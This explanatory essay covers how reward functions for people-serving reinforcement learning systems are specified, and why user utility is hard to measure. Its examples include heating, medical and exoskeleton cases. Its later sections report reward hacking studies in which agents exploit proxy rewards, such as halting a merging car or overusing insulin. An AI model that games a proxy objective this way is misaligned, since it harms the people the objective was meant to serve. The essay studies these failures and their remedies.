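# Specifying rewards for reinforcement learning systems that serve people, and the difficulty of measuring what users value

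## What a reward function is and where the user enters it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. In chess or Go, the reward comes from the rules and is undisputed, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

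Systems that serve people have no built-in score. A controller that heats a home, an app that times reminders to take medicine, a self-driving car and a chatbot all affect how well things go for someone, and a person has to express that as a number before the learning can start. The designer may write a formula, ask users questions, or fit a model to their judgements and behaviour. All three methods are difficult because no instrument measures what a user values.

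### A furnace as a decision process

A controller in an occupied house might set the furnace to on or off every fifteen minutes. At each step it reads the *state*, which consists of the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature, the time of day, and whether anyone is at home. It then selects an *action*, on or off. The action and the weather both affect the next state, and the controller receives a *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

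Engineers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that helps predict what comes next. In an old stone house, air temperature alone would not be enough, because the walls may still be giving off yesterday's heat. The designer would have to add something like wall temperature to the state.

Running the furnace at five in the morning costs gas now and pays off at seven, so the reward of a single step says little. The learner aims instead at the *return*, the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour, usually with later rewards counting for less:

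G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A value below 1 keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, and it gives more weight to earlier rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. For a furnace controlled in fifteen-minute steps, the same reward a day away (96 steps) counts as about 0.38.

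The discount factor encodes an assumption about how much less the occupant values later comfort than comfort now. Suppose the furnace warms a concrete floor, so that heat bought now, at a cost of 1, produces comfort worth 1.2 five hours (20 steps) later. With γ = 0.99, that comfort counts as 0.98, so the best policy leaves the furnace off. With γ = 0.999, it counts as 1.18, so the best policy turns the furnace on. If the occupant doesn't value comfort five hours from now nearly a fifth less than comfort now, 0.99 is wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the reward function and the discount factor as a pair, because together they determine how possible courses of events are ranked.

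### The quantity with no sensor

A thermometer and a gas meter record the house's temperature and fuel use. The controller can learn from a winter of these logs how fast the house cools and how much fuel it takes to warm it again. The logs don't record how good it was to sit in the living room at 18 degrees, because only the occupant experienced that. A formula that somebody wrote or fitted computes the controller's reward from the sensor readings.

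Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction" of the research literature. They also note that a domain's dynamics are often fairly stable while rewards vary with the user. For example, two families in identical houses need the same model of heat loss but may well need different rewards.

Their paper describes how even a user who is willing to help can confuse immediate reward with long-term value. An occupant who gets home at six will probably agree that a warm, empty house at half past five is good, but it is good only because it leads to a warm, occupied house at six. A designer who rewards both counts the same comfort twice, and the controller will learn to overheat empty rooms.

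*User utility* is a number expressing how good an outcome is for the person the system serves. The outcome can be a whole evening or a whole winter. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) equates the return of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) in reinforcement learning with its utility in utility theory. A policy's score is its average return. On this view, a reward function assigns utility in parts along the trajectory, so it matters what kind of number utility is.

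### Why an order of preference is not enough

The occupant prefers an evening at 21 degrees to one at 18, and one at 18 to one at 12. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 record this order, and so do 10, 1 and 0, or 10, 9 and 0. Numbers used this way form an *ordinal scale*, in which only their order matters. An ordinal scale is enough for the controller as long as each action leads to a known result.

Now let the furnace be old. At moderate output it reliably gives 18 degrees. At full output it gives 21 degrees half the time, and the other half it trips its safety cut-out and the house falls to 12. The expected scores come out as follows:

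| Scores for 21°, 18°, 12° | Moderate output | Full output | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 10, 1, 0 | 1 | 5 | full |
| 10, 9, 0 | 9 | 5 | moderate |

All three sets of scores agree with the occupant's order, but they give three different recommendations. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) trace this problem to the order, which doesn't specify how much more the occupant prefers one evening to another. The remedy is to look at preferences between gambles as well as between certain outcomes.

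In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The first two conditions are that the person can compare any two gambles and that these comparisons never run in a circle. The third is that if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. The fourth is that mixing the same additional gamble, with the same probability, into both sides of a comparison never reverses it. The preferences determine the utility function completely, except for its zero point and the size of its unit.

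The proof comes close to giving a procedure for assigning utilities. We assign 1 to the 21-degree evening and 0 to the 12-degree evening, then find the gamble between them that the occupant considers exactly as good as a certain 18 degrees. If that gamble is an 80% chance of 21 degrees and a 20% chance of 12, the utility of 18 degrees is 0.8. Running the furnace at full output, with a 50% chance of failure, has a utility of 0.5, so moderate output is better. Full output would be better only if the furnace held up more than 80% of the time.

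Utility of this kind sits on an *interval scale*, like temperature in Celsius. It makes no sense to say that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C, but the rise from 10 to 20 really is twice the rise from 10 to 15. Likewise the step from 18 degrees down to 12 costs this occupant four times as much as the step from 21 down to 18. (The 0.8 reflects the occupant's attitude to risk along with the dislike of cold, and the theorem offers no way of pulling the two apart.)

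The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which people do not always meet. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it as the designer's justification for building reward functions from preferences, then goes through the ways practice departs from it. Measured preferences may be circular, they shift with how a screen displays the options, and they change over time.

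There is also a gap between having a utility for whole evenings and having a reward for each quarter of an hour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one more condition, that the past makes no difference when a person compares futures starting from the same state. Utility then takes the form

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + m(step) × u(the rest),

with a reward r and a positive multiplier m for each step. Discounting is the case where m equals γ everywhere. The plain sum of rewards, with m equal to 1, needs a stronger assumption still. An occupant who finds the third cold hour in a row much worse than the first breaks the condition if the state holds only the current temperature. Adding "hours since the room was last warm" to the state would repair it.

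### Weighted sums, and which changes to the numbers matter

Most outcomes that people care about have several sides. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everybody outside the car. The designer has to quantify each of these attributes and then combine them into one number. The commonest way of combining them is a weighted sum:

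R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures one attribute, and each w sets how much that attribute counts. The ratio of two weights is an *exchange rate*, the amount of one attribute that offsets a unit of the other. For example, if a heating controller measures reward in money, its weight on energy is the tariff, but someone still has to set a price for discomfort.

The additive form assumes that the value of warmth does not depend on the size of the bill. Consistent with that assumption, it cannot distinguish between two coin flips. In the first, heads gives a warm house and a high bill, and tails gives a cold house and a low bill. In the second, heads gives a warm house and a low bill, and tails gives a cold house and a high bill. Both flips give a one-half chance of warmth and a one-half chance of a high bill, so every weighted sum of warmth and cost gives them the same expected reward.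 An occupant who would be furious to pay a high bill for a cold house prefers the first flip, and no choice of weights can represent that preference. The designer would need an extra term for the combination of a cold house and a high bill.

Where the weighted sum does fit, only some changes to it are harmless. Suppose someone has managed to score each hour's comfort from 0 to 1, and three heating policies produce the invented hourly averages below.

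| Policy | Comfort | Energy, kWh | 4 × comfort − energy | Same, times 10 | Same, plus 5 | 8 × comfort − energy | 1 × comfort − energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady heat | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 16 | 6.6 | **5.2** | −1.1 |
| Night setback | 0.8 | 1.4 | **1.8** | **18** | **6.8** | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| Frugal | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 12 | 6.2 | 3.2 | **−0.3** |

Multiplying every reward by ten or adding five to it leaves night setback as the best policy. If the task never ends, each policy earns its average reward every hour and γ is 0.99 per hour, the returns are 100 times the hourly averages, or 160, 180 and 120. Adding five to every hourly reward raises each policy's return by 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) state in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that, for endless discounted tasks, scaling rewards by a positive factor or shifting them by a constant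 never changes the set of best policies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the same choice of zero and unit open.

The guarantee applies to which policy is best more than to how an algorithm learns it. A constant shift is one of a wider family of additions to the reward that leave the best policy unchanged. Designers use these additions in reward shaping (extra rewards meant to speed up learning), but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that some learning algorithms may behave differently with and without them.

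Changing the weight on comfort relative to energy, however, can change which policy is best. The frugal policy is best when the weight is below 2, night setback when it is between 2 and 6, and steady heat when it is above 6. A designer choosing among these three policies would only need to know which range the weight falls in.

Adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy is best when a task can end early. Suppose a controller has to warm the house to 20 degrees before the occupant arrives, the episode ends when the house reaches that temperature, and each step gives a reward of −1. A policy that takes 4 steps gets a total of −4, which is better than the −10 for a policy that takes 10 steps. If 2 is added to every reward, the totals become +4 and +10, and the best policy is never to reach 20 degrees. The opposite problem can occur when every reward is negative because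 the designer included only penalties. If the episode ends when an annoyed occupant switches the controller off, a policy that provokes the occupant early may get the highest return.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a case where this happens by accident. Data on people's preferences can leave the constant in a learned function arbitrary, and its value then determines whether the agent favors ending the task. One solution the paper gives is to treat the end as a state that leads only back to itself and always has zero reward, which gives zero a definite meaning.

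### True reward, proxy reward and misspecification

The *true reward* ranks behaviours as the people the system is meant to serve would rank them on reflection. Usually nobody knows it. The *proxy reward* is the measurable quantity that the system optimises instead. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from traffic control, where the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time and the proxy is their average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic, but the policy that maximises average speed produces a worse total commute time than typical human driving. A good correlation under present behaviour therefore doesn't show that a proxy is safe to optimise.

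*Misspecification* is a difference between the proxy and the true reward that changes which behaviour ranks best. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead measures the numerical gap, averaging the absolute difference between the two rewards over the situations a policy visits. This is reasonable when both rewards are on the same scale, but it can mislead when they aren't. Suppose the true reward is 4 × comfort − energy. A proxy ten times as large is off by 16.2 for night setback, but it is harmless because it ranks every policy the same way. A proxy with a comfort weight of 6.5 is off by only 2.0 for the same policy, yet it changes the top-ranked policy to steady heat.

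Which behaviour ranks best depends on what is possible, so the same reward function can produce the right behaviour one winter and the wrong behaviour the next. Gleave and colleagues show this with three abstract states, but the three evenings can also illustrate it. The occupant prefers 21 degrees to 18 and 18 to 12, but an error in a formula makes the proxy rank 12 above 18. The error goes unnoticed in mild weather because the controller keeps the house at 21. During a frost, when the furnace can reach only 18, the controller lets the house cool to 12.

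## Deciding what the reward should measure, and why user utility resists measurement

Before writing a formula, a designer has to decide what the reward should measure. For a heating controller, this means deciding whose evenings count, whether the reward covers one night or the whole winter, and whether a good evening is one that the occupant expected to like, chose, or enjoyed at the time. A designer who simply rewards a thermometer reading of 21 degrees has made all of these choices, probably without noticing.

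### Whose outcomes, and over what period

Suppose a tenant works from home, the tenant's partner is out all day, and the landlord pays for the gas. A heating controller that learns only from the tenant's thermostat settings leaves the partner's comfort and the landlord's bill out of the reward. A chatbot's reward can leave out even the users' own preferences, because the people who supply the judgements are often not the users. Developers commonly have crowdworkers compare pairs of answers, fit a model to the comparisons, and use the model's score as the reward. Lambert and colleagues hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

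The period over which a reward is measured can affect whether a system looks useful. *The impact of a commercial lower extremity exoskeleton on metabolic load* (2025) reports a pilot study in which nine people did a demanding military task with and without a powered ankle exoskeleton, a motorised brace that helps the wearer push off the ground. With the exoskeleton they burned about 1 kilocalorie less per minute, but their total for the task did not differ significantly. A reward based on the rate would be higher with the device, while one based on the total might not be. With only nine people, the study could also have missed a real difference in the total. In a house, a reward measured over single evenings would miss damp, which takes a winter of low temperatures to show on the walls.

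### Expecting, choosing and experiencing

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish several meanings of "utility" in *Back to Bentham?*. *Experienced utility* is pleasure and pain, which is how Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher in their title, used the word. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Modern economists usually use the word in this sense, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives this kind of utility from choices between gambles. *Predicted utility* is what a person believes an outcome will feel like.

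The first example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and their decision utilities are equal even though one of them hurts him.

People with ordinary memories make similar choices. In an experiment by Kahneman and three co-authors, first published in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), each participant held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C, which most people still found painful but less so. Half the participants did the long trial first. When they later chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it involved more pain in total.

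Most participants could say correctly how long each trial had lasted, and all of them pulled their hands out as soon as they could, so they had neither misjudged the time nor enjoyed the cold. Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by proposing that people remember an episode by averaging its worst moment and its end, and mostly ignore its length. In the long trial, 21 participants recorded a clear drop in pain, on average from 8.5 at one minute to 4.4 at the end, on a scale from 0 to 14. If the pain peaked at one minute, the remembered score is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Of these 21 people, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt no clear drop.

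The same pattern appeared among colonoscopy patients, who reported their pain every minute. The average of their worst and final reports correlated 0.67 with their later rating of the whole procedure, while its length, which varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes, correlated only 0.03 with that rating. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled the research on this "peak-end rule" and found a large effect, stronger than that of duration.

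This matters for any system that learns from ratings. A thermostat app that asks "How was your evening?" at bedtime may get answers that depend heavily on the last half hour. A controller trained on those answers could learn to leave the house cold until nine and heat it just before the question. Kahneman and colleagues warn that their experiments used short episodes in which people sat passively through something either pleasant or unpleasant, and an evening at home is longer and more mixed. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects also depended on whether people were asked for a global judgement or a more specific one. As one remedy, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average.

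People also make errors when they predict what they will like. Kahneman and colleagues describe two experiments in which people repeatedly ate ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or listened to music, for a week, and failed to foresee how their liking for it would change. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, attribute such errors partly to people underestimating how far they will adapt and partly to people exaggerating the importance of whatever they are thinking about. An occupant who hears in September that the living room will be at 18 degrees all winter probably imagines the first chilly evening, but by the fortieth may have bought a thicker jumper and stopped noticing the cold.

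### From moments to a total

If experience is what counts, the designer needs a rule for adding up moments. Kahneman and colleagues derive one from three assumptions. A neutral stretch of time adds nothing to the total. Making any moment better never lowers the total. Replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, regardless of what comes before or after. It then follows that

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

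where u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, and v rescales those feelings so that adding them makes sense, with v(0) = 0 for a neutral moment.

If we divide this integral into quarter-hours, it becomes an undiscounted return in which each reward is the value of the feeling in that quarter-hour, so an hour of comfort counts the same whether it comes tonight or in March. The neutral zero also removes the arbitrary constant that can make a controller prolong or shorten a task for no good reason.

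Kahneman and colleagues defend the assumption that stretches of time can be judged separately by arguing that the feeling at each moment already reflects what came before. They acknowledge that whether someone would rather go for a strenuous walk or read a book in the afternoon depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. A controller that predicts feelings at each moment from sensors still has to include information about the earlier hours in its state.

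In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) raises philosophical problems with both treating moments as separate and weighting all times equally. Equal weighting implies that an evening in which feelings steadily improve has the same total utility as that evening in reverse. Some people would dispute that even when thinking carefully about their own lives.

Experience also doesn't cover everything a reward needs to measure. A reminder to take blood-pressure tablets interrupts the user's dinner, but the user never feels the stroke it helps to prevent. A reward that summed the user's moment-to-moment experience over a month would probably train the app not to send the reminder. Kahneman and colleagues restrict their theory to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience the relevant standard. That judgment is reasonable for heating a living room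 but much less so for medication.

Even a reward for heating has to combine reported experience with choices. Occupants can report how the room feels, but that report doesn't capture the gas bill, so the designer has to learn how much they would pay for warmth from what they choose or say they would choose. Relying on choices also leaves more of the decision with the user. The cold-water result weakens the claim that people always know what is good for them, but Kahneman and colleagues point to other reasons not to overrule people, including the value of freedom and the risk that those with power will abuse it.

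### A comfort formula tested on occupants

Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure to the feeling of temperature. If someone puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, and one pail is warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. People recognise this neutral feeling reliably, but different temperatures can produce it. A thermometer is therefore an uncertain guide to comfort, and heating engineers have long used a more elaborate formula.

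Povl Ole Fanger, a Danish engineer, developed the *predicted mean vote* (PMV) from climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mostly of college age. It estimates the average answer that a group would give on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The inputs are air temperature, heat radiating from surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity:

PMV = (0.303e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

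M is the heat a person's body produces, in watts per square metre of skin. L is that heat minus the heat a comfortable body would lose in the same room. For someone working at a desk, with M around 70, an L of 19 watts per square metre gives a PMV of about +1, or "slightly warm". A companion formula uses PMV to predict the percentage of people who are dissatisfied, which is 5% when PMV is 0.

Widely used building standards rely on PMV, and Li, Rezgui and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an adaptation table to enhance the accuracy*, note the implicit assumption that it works for a large population. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, tested it on a database from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. The database combines more than 50 field studies from around the world, and for 56,771 records they could compare the PMV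 with what the occupant said.

PMV predicted the right category on the seven-point scale 34% of the time, and only 25% of the time in homes. About 41% of the occupants in the comparison had answered "neutral", so always guessing "neutral" would have been right more often. When PMV predicted "cold", it was right 7% of the time, compared with 14% for picking one of the seven categories at random.

Fanger designed PMV for groups, so it was bound to miss many individuals. But it also did badly on averages. Cheung and colleagues fitted the line

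average vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

which means that in a room with a PMV of −2 ("cool"), the average occupant votes about −0.7, not quite "slightly cool". Nearly three quarters of the occupants in rooms that PMV classed as cool or cold found the temperature acceptable. In rooms it classed as neutral, a quarter found the temperature unacceptable, where the companion formula predicts 5%. A controller with PMV in its reward would burn gas to fix cold that most occupants accept, and would also miss people who are uncomfortable in a supposedly neutral room.

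Some of the error may come from the inputs, since the researchers had to estimate people's clothing and activity. Cheung and colleagues could not separate these input errors from errors in the formula itself. A home controller is in a worse position because it has no sensor to detect what people are wearing.

For comparison, they built a model that used only air temperature and chose its cut-offs to fit the database. It counted everything from 18 to 30 °C as neutral and was right 43% of the time. This is more accurate than PMV but barely more accurate than guessing "neutral" every time, so the result is better evidence against PMV than for the simple model.

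The more promising alternative is a *personal comfort model*, which learns one person's responses instead of a population's average. Cheung and colleagues cite work by Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2018) that predicted individuals' preferences from how they used heating and cooling, and describe it as much more accurate than PMV. However, each new occupant has to supply data before the model is useful to them.

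### Savings that users do not notice

PMV is at least meant to predict a feeling, but engineers sometimes optimise a quantity that users may not feel at all. Designers of walking exoskeletons, for example, mostly try to reduce the energy the wearer burns, which they can measure in a laboratory from the wearer's breath. Comfort, stability and preference are harder to measure.

Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, tested whether wearers notice the energy an exoskeleton saves them. Ten people walked on a treadmill in powered ankle exoskeletons, and the pattern of assistance changed every two minutes. After each change, the participant gave a thumbs up or down to say whether the effort was higher than before. Most participants made about 100 of these comparisons over several days, while the researchers measured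 their energy use.

For each person, the researchers fitted a curve giving the probability of answering "higher" when energy use had risen by x per cent:

P(x) = 0.02 + 0.96 / (1 + e^(−βx))

With no change, the probability is 50%, which is guessing. A larger β means a steeper curve and a more sensitive person. The *just-noticeable difference* is the change that a person judges correctly 75% of the time.

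The smallest saving that wearers could reliably notice averaged 22.7%. The typical saving from exoskeletons over the previous decade was 9.6%, which an average wearer would judge correctly about 61% of the time. Individual estimates ranged from 6.4% to 69.9%, and three of the ten people would probably notice a typical saving. The top estimate sits at the 70% ceiling that the researchers had set for their analysis, which suggests that this person could hardly tell. Moving the ceiling to 60% or 80% changed the average by less than one percentage point.

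Energy savings that people don't notice may still have value. Earlier experiments found that people drift towards ways of walking that save energy even when the difference is only about 5%, so the body may respond to savings that the person can't report. A saving that nobody notices in two minutes might also matter after eight hours. Medrano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that people will choose to wear an exoskeleton only if they can perceive a benefit early on. Energy use could then be a fair measure of physical strain but a poor predictor of whether anyone wants the device. The same could be true of a heating reward that penalises every tenth of a degree.

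### Different questions, different values

When no sensor can measure what people value, the designer can ask them directly, but their answers depend on how they are asked. Health economists have two standard ways of valuing a state of health, such as living with chronic back pain, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

The *standard gamble* is von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure with ten years in full health and immediate death as the best and worst outcomes. If a person finds ten certain years with the pain as good as an 80% chance of ten years in full health and a 20% chance of immediate death, that person values living with the pain at 0.80. In the *time trade-off*, the person says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the pain. An answer of eight years would also give 0.80.

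The two methods often disagree, and the standard gamble usually gives the higher value. This can happen without anyone being confused. Suppose a person values the first years of life more than later ones, so that the utility of t healthy years is √t, and the pain reduces it to 0.8 × √t. The standard gamble gives 0.80, because both sides of the comparison involve ten years. In the time trade-off, the person looks for the number of healthy years x at which

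√x = 0.8 × √10

which gives x = 6.4 and a value of 0.64. The time trade-off treats all years as equally valuable, and this person doesn't. Fear of the gamble itself can widen the gap further, because somebody who dreads a small chance of immediate death will demand better odds before accepting it.

The gap between the two measurements would matter to a system that weighs pain relief against side effects. The loss from pain is 0.20 of full health when measured by the standard gamble and 0.36 when measured by the time trade-off. Switching from the first method to the second would nearly double the weight on pain, and the designer may have chosen between them for convenience.

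Changing how options are presented can reverse which one people prefer. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people saw descriptions of painful episodes like those in the cold-water trials. They almost always preferred the episode with less pain when they compared a long one with a short one side by side, but when they judged a series of episodes one at a time, most implicitly ranked episodes with more pain above those with less.

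### Whether there is anything to measure

These results invite the more radical objection that people may decide how much they value an 18-degree evening only when somebody asks, using whatever the question brings to mind. If so, even a good question has no existing value to reveal, and the designer partly creates the preference that the reward then treats as a fact about the user.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models from human judgements, Lambert describes several versions of this doubt. Some behavioural economists argue that preferences don't exist as such, and that the word is a convenient label for habits, social norms, duties and legal constraints. Others think preferences exist but are prohibitively hard to measure, because people also have preferences about their preferences. An occupant might want the heating on but wish they didn't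 want it. Lambert adds the practical problem that people may shift their standards as they judge many examples in a row, while the model fitted to their answers treats each judgement as independent.

The evidence doesn't show that people's answers are arbitrary, though. In the colonoscopy research, an observer's minute-by-minute estimates of the patients' pain predicted the patients' own later ratings, with a correlation of 0.71. That much agreement would be unlikely if the ratings were only a product of the questionnaire. Kahneman and colleagues call the measurement of experience "a difficult technical problem, not a hopeless quest." Their case is strongest for pain and warmth, which have a physical basis, and weaker for preferences such as which of two poems people like better.

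A designer also doesn't need an exact value. Among the three heating policies compared earlier, night setback was best for any weight on comfort between 2 and 6. If one way of asking gives a weight of 3 and another gives 5, the estimates differ widely, but night setback is best either way. If the weights are 1.5 and 3, the frugal policy is best for the first and night setback for the second. Even then, choosing the wrong one of these two policies leaves the occupant worse off by at most the equivalent of 0.3 kWh an hour, because the two are almost equally good near the threshold of 2.

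A rough scale can be good enough to choose a policy, provided the designer asks in more than one way and checks that the choice stays the same. The scale has to be used in conditions similar to those in which people gave their answers, since a weight that an occupant chose during a mild autumn may not hold in a week of frost. It is also much safer to use the scale to compare three policies than the huge number that a learning algorithm can try, some of which may score well only because the scale is wrong.

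## What a wrong reward costs

If a reward omits something the occupant values, a learning algorithm will trade away any amount of it for a slightly higher score.

### How optimisation drains an omitted good

Suppose a house runs on a battery that supplies 10 units of electricity a day for heating (a) and hot water (b). The occupant's utility is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The designer has a thermometer in the living room but no sensor in the water tank, so the reward is only √a.

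| Stage | Heating, a | Hot water, b | Proxy reward, √a | User utility, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 6 units unused | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Spare units go to heating | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Hot water's units go to heating | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Best possible split | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

The controller first spends the spare electricity on heating, which raises utility by half. After that, it can only increase the reward by taking electricity from the hot water, so the reward keeps rising while utility falls. If an engineer asked the occupant about the system before utility began to fall, the occupant would say it was working well. The reward was already just as wrong, but the spare electricity hid the problem.

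In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources prevent these attributes from all increasing together indefinitely, and the proxy reward counts only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. That would increase the reward, so the system could not have finished optimising.

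How much this matters depends on how bad the minimum is. With no hot water, the occupant's utility is still higher than at the start, 3.16 against 2.83. If the utility were ln a + ln b instead, the occupant would be worse off than at the start once hot water fell below about 0.42 units, and the loss would grow without limit as b approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which losses can be of any size. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

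Some omitted costs are outside the system the designer had in mind. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) points out that a smart thermostat may make a house warm enough for other appliances to use more electricity. Occupants may also dress differently, which changes the temperatures they want and therefore the data the thermostat learns from.

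Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The system could hold every omitted attribute constant, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. Or a person could keep changing the proxy. In the battery example, a designer who noticed the lukewarm showers at the second stage could reward hot water for a while, which would move the split back towards 5 and 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can keep improving utility, provided that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes.

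### Goodhart's law

A broader principle, Goodhart's law, is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why this happens to rewards. It represents every possible policy as a point in a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If the true reward increases in roughly the same direction, both rise at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In the battery example, the limit of 10 units corresponds to the face.

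To estimate how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial decision problems, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They gave each problem a random true reward, built proxies at varying distances from it, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The effect was milder for agents that gave little weight to later rewards.

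The 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often an engineer's reward will fail, since engineers don't write rewards at random. It also doesn't count proxies that lead to a mediocre result and stay there. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall, but in the battery example, stopping before the fall would still leave the occupant at 4.24, below the best possible 4.47.

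### Traffic, an epidemic and insulin

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran a controlled test of these ideas in four simulators, where researchers can calculate a true reward and hide it from the agent. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards and then scored the agents on the true reward.

| Simulator and true objective | Proxy reward | Did the true reward drop? |
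|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, little acceleration | Too little weight on acceleration | No |
| | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 policy: health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | No |
| | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
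| Blood glucose: low expected cost to the patient | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |
| Riverraid, an Atari game: points and smooth flying | Too little weight on smooth flying | No |
| | Penalty for shooting | No |

Pan and colleagues got these results mainly by varying the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also varied how long the agents trained, how precisely they could act and how well they could observe their environment. More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In the epidemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

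In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. Agents with small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This kept the many cars on the highway moving and raised the average speed, but the average commute got longer because the people in the stopped car never arrived. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, so a designer extrapolating from smaller agents would have had little warning.

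In the epidemic simulator, the agent with the larger network imposed restrictions earlier. It kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which is good for health and the economy. But the proxy left out political consequences, and the agent did worse on these because the public may resist strict rules when few people are visibly ill.

The glucose result depends more on a judgement about what the patient wants. The proxy measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The larger agents lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. A patient who cared more about health than money would consider this an improvement. *Correlated Proxies* later reversed the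 roles in a glucose simulator, with health as the true reward and a measure that favoured cheaper insulin as the proxy.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, damage occurred even when the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* allows for this by defining *reward hacking* relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces, and reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same test.

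Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so data on human driving contain next to no evidence about what average speed means when somebody does. The remedy in *Correlated Proxies* is to subtract a penalty for visiting situations more often than the base policy does. The penalty uses

χ² = average of (new frequency ÷ base frequency − 1)

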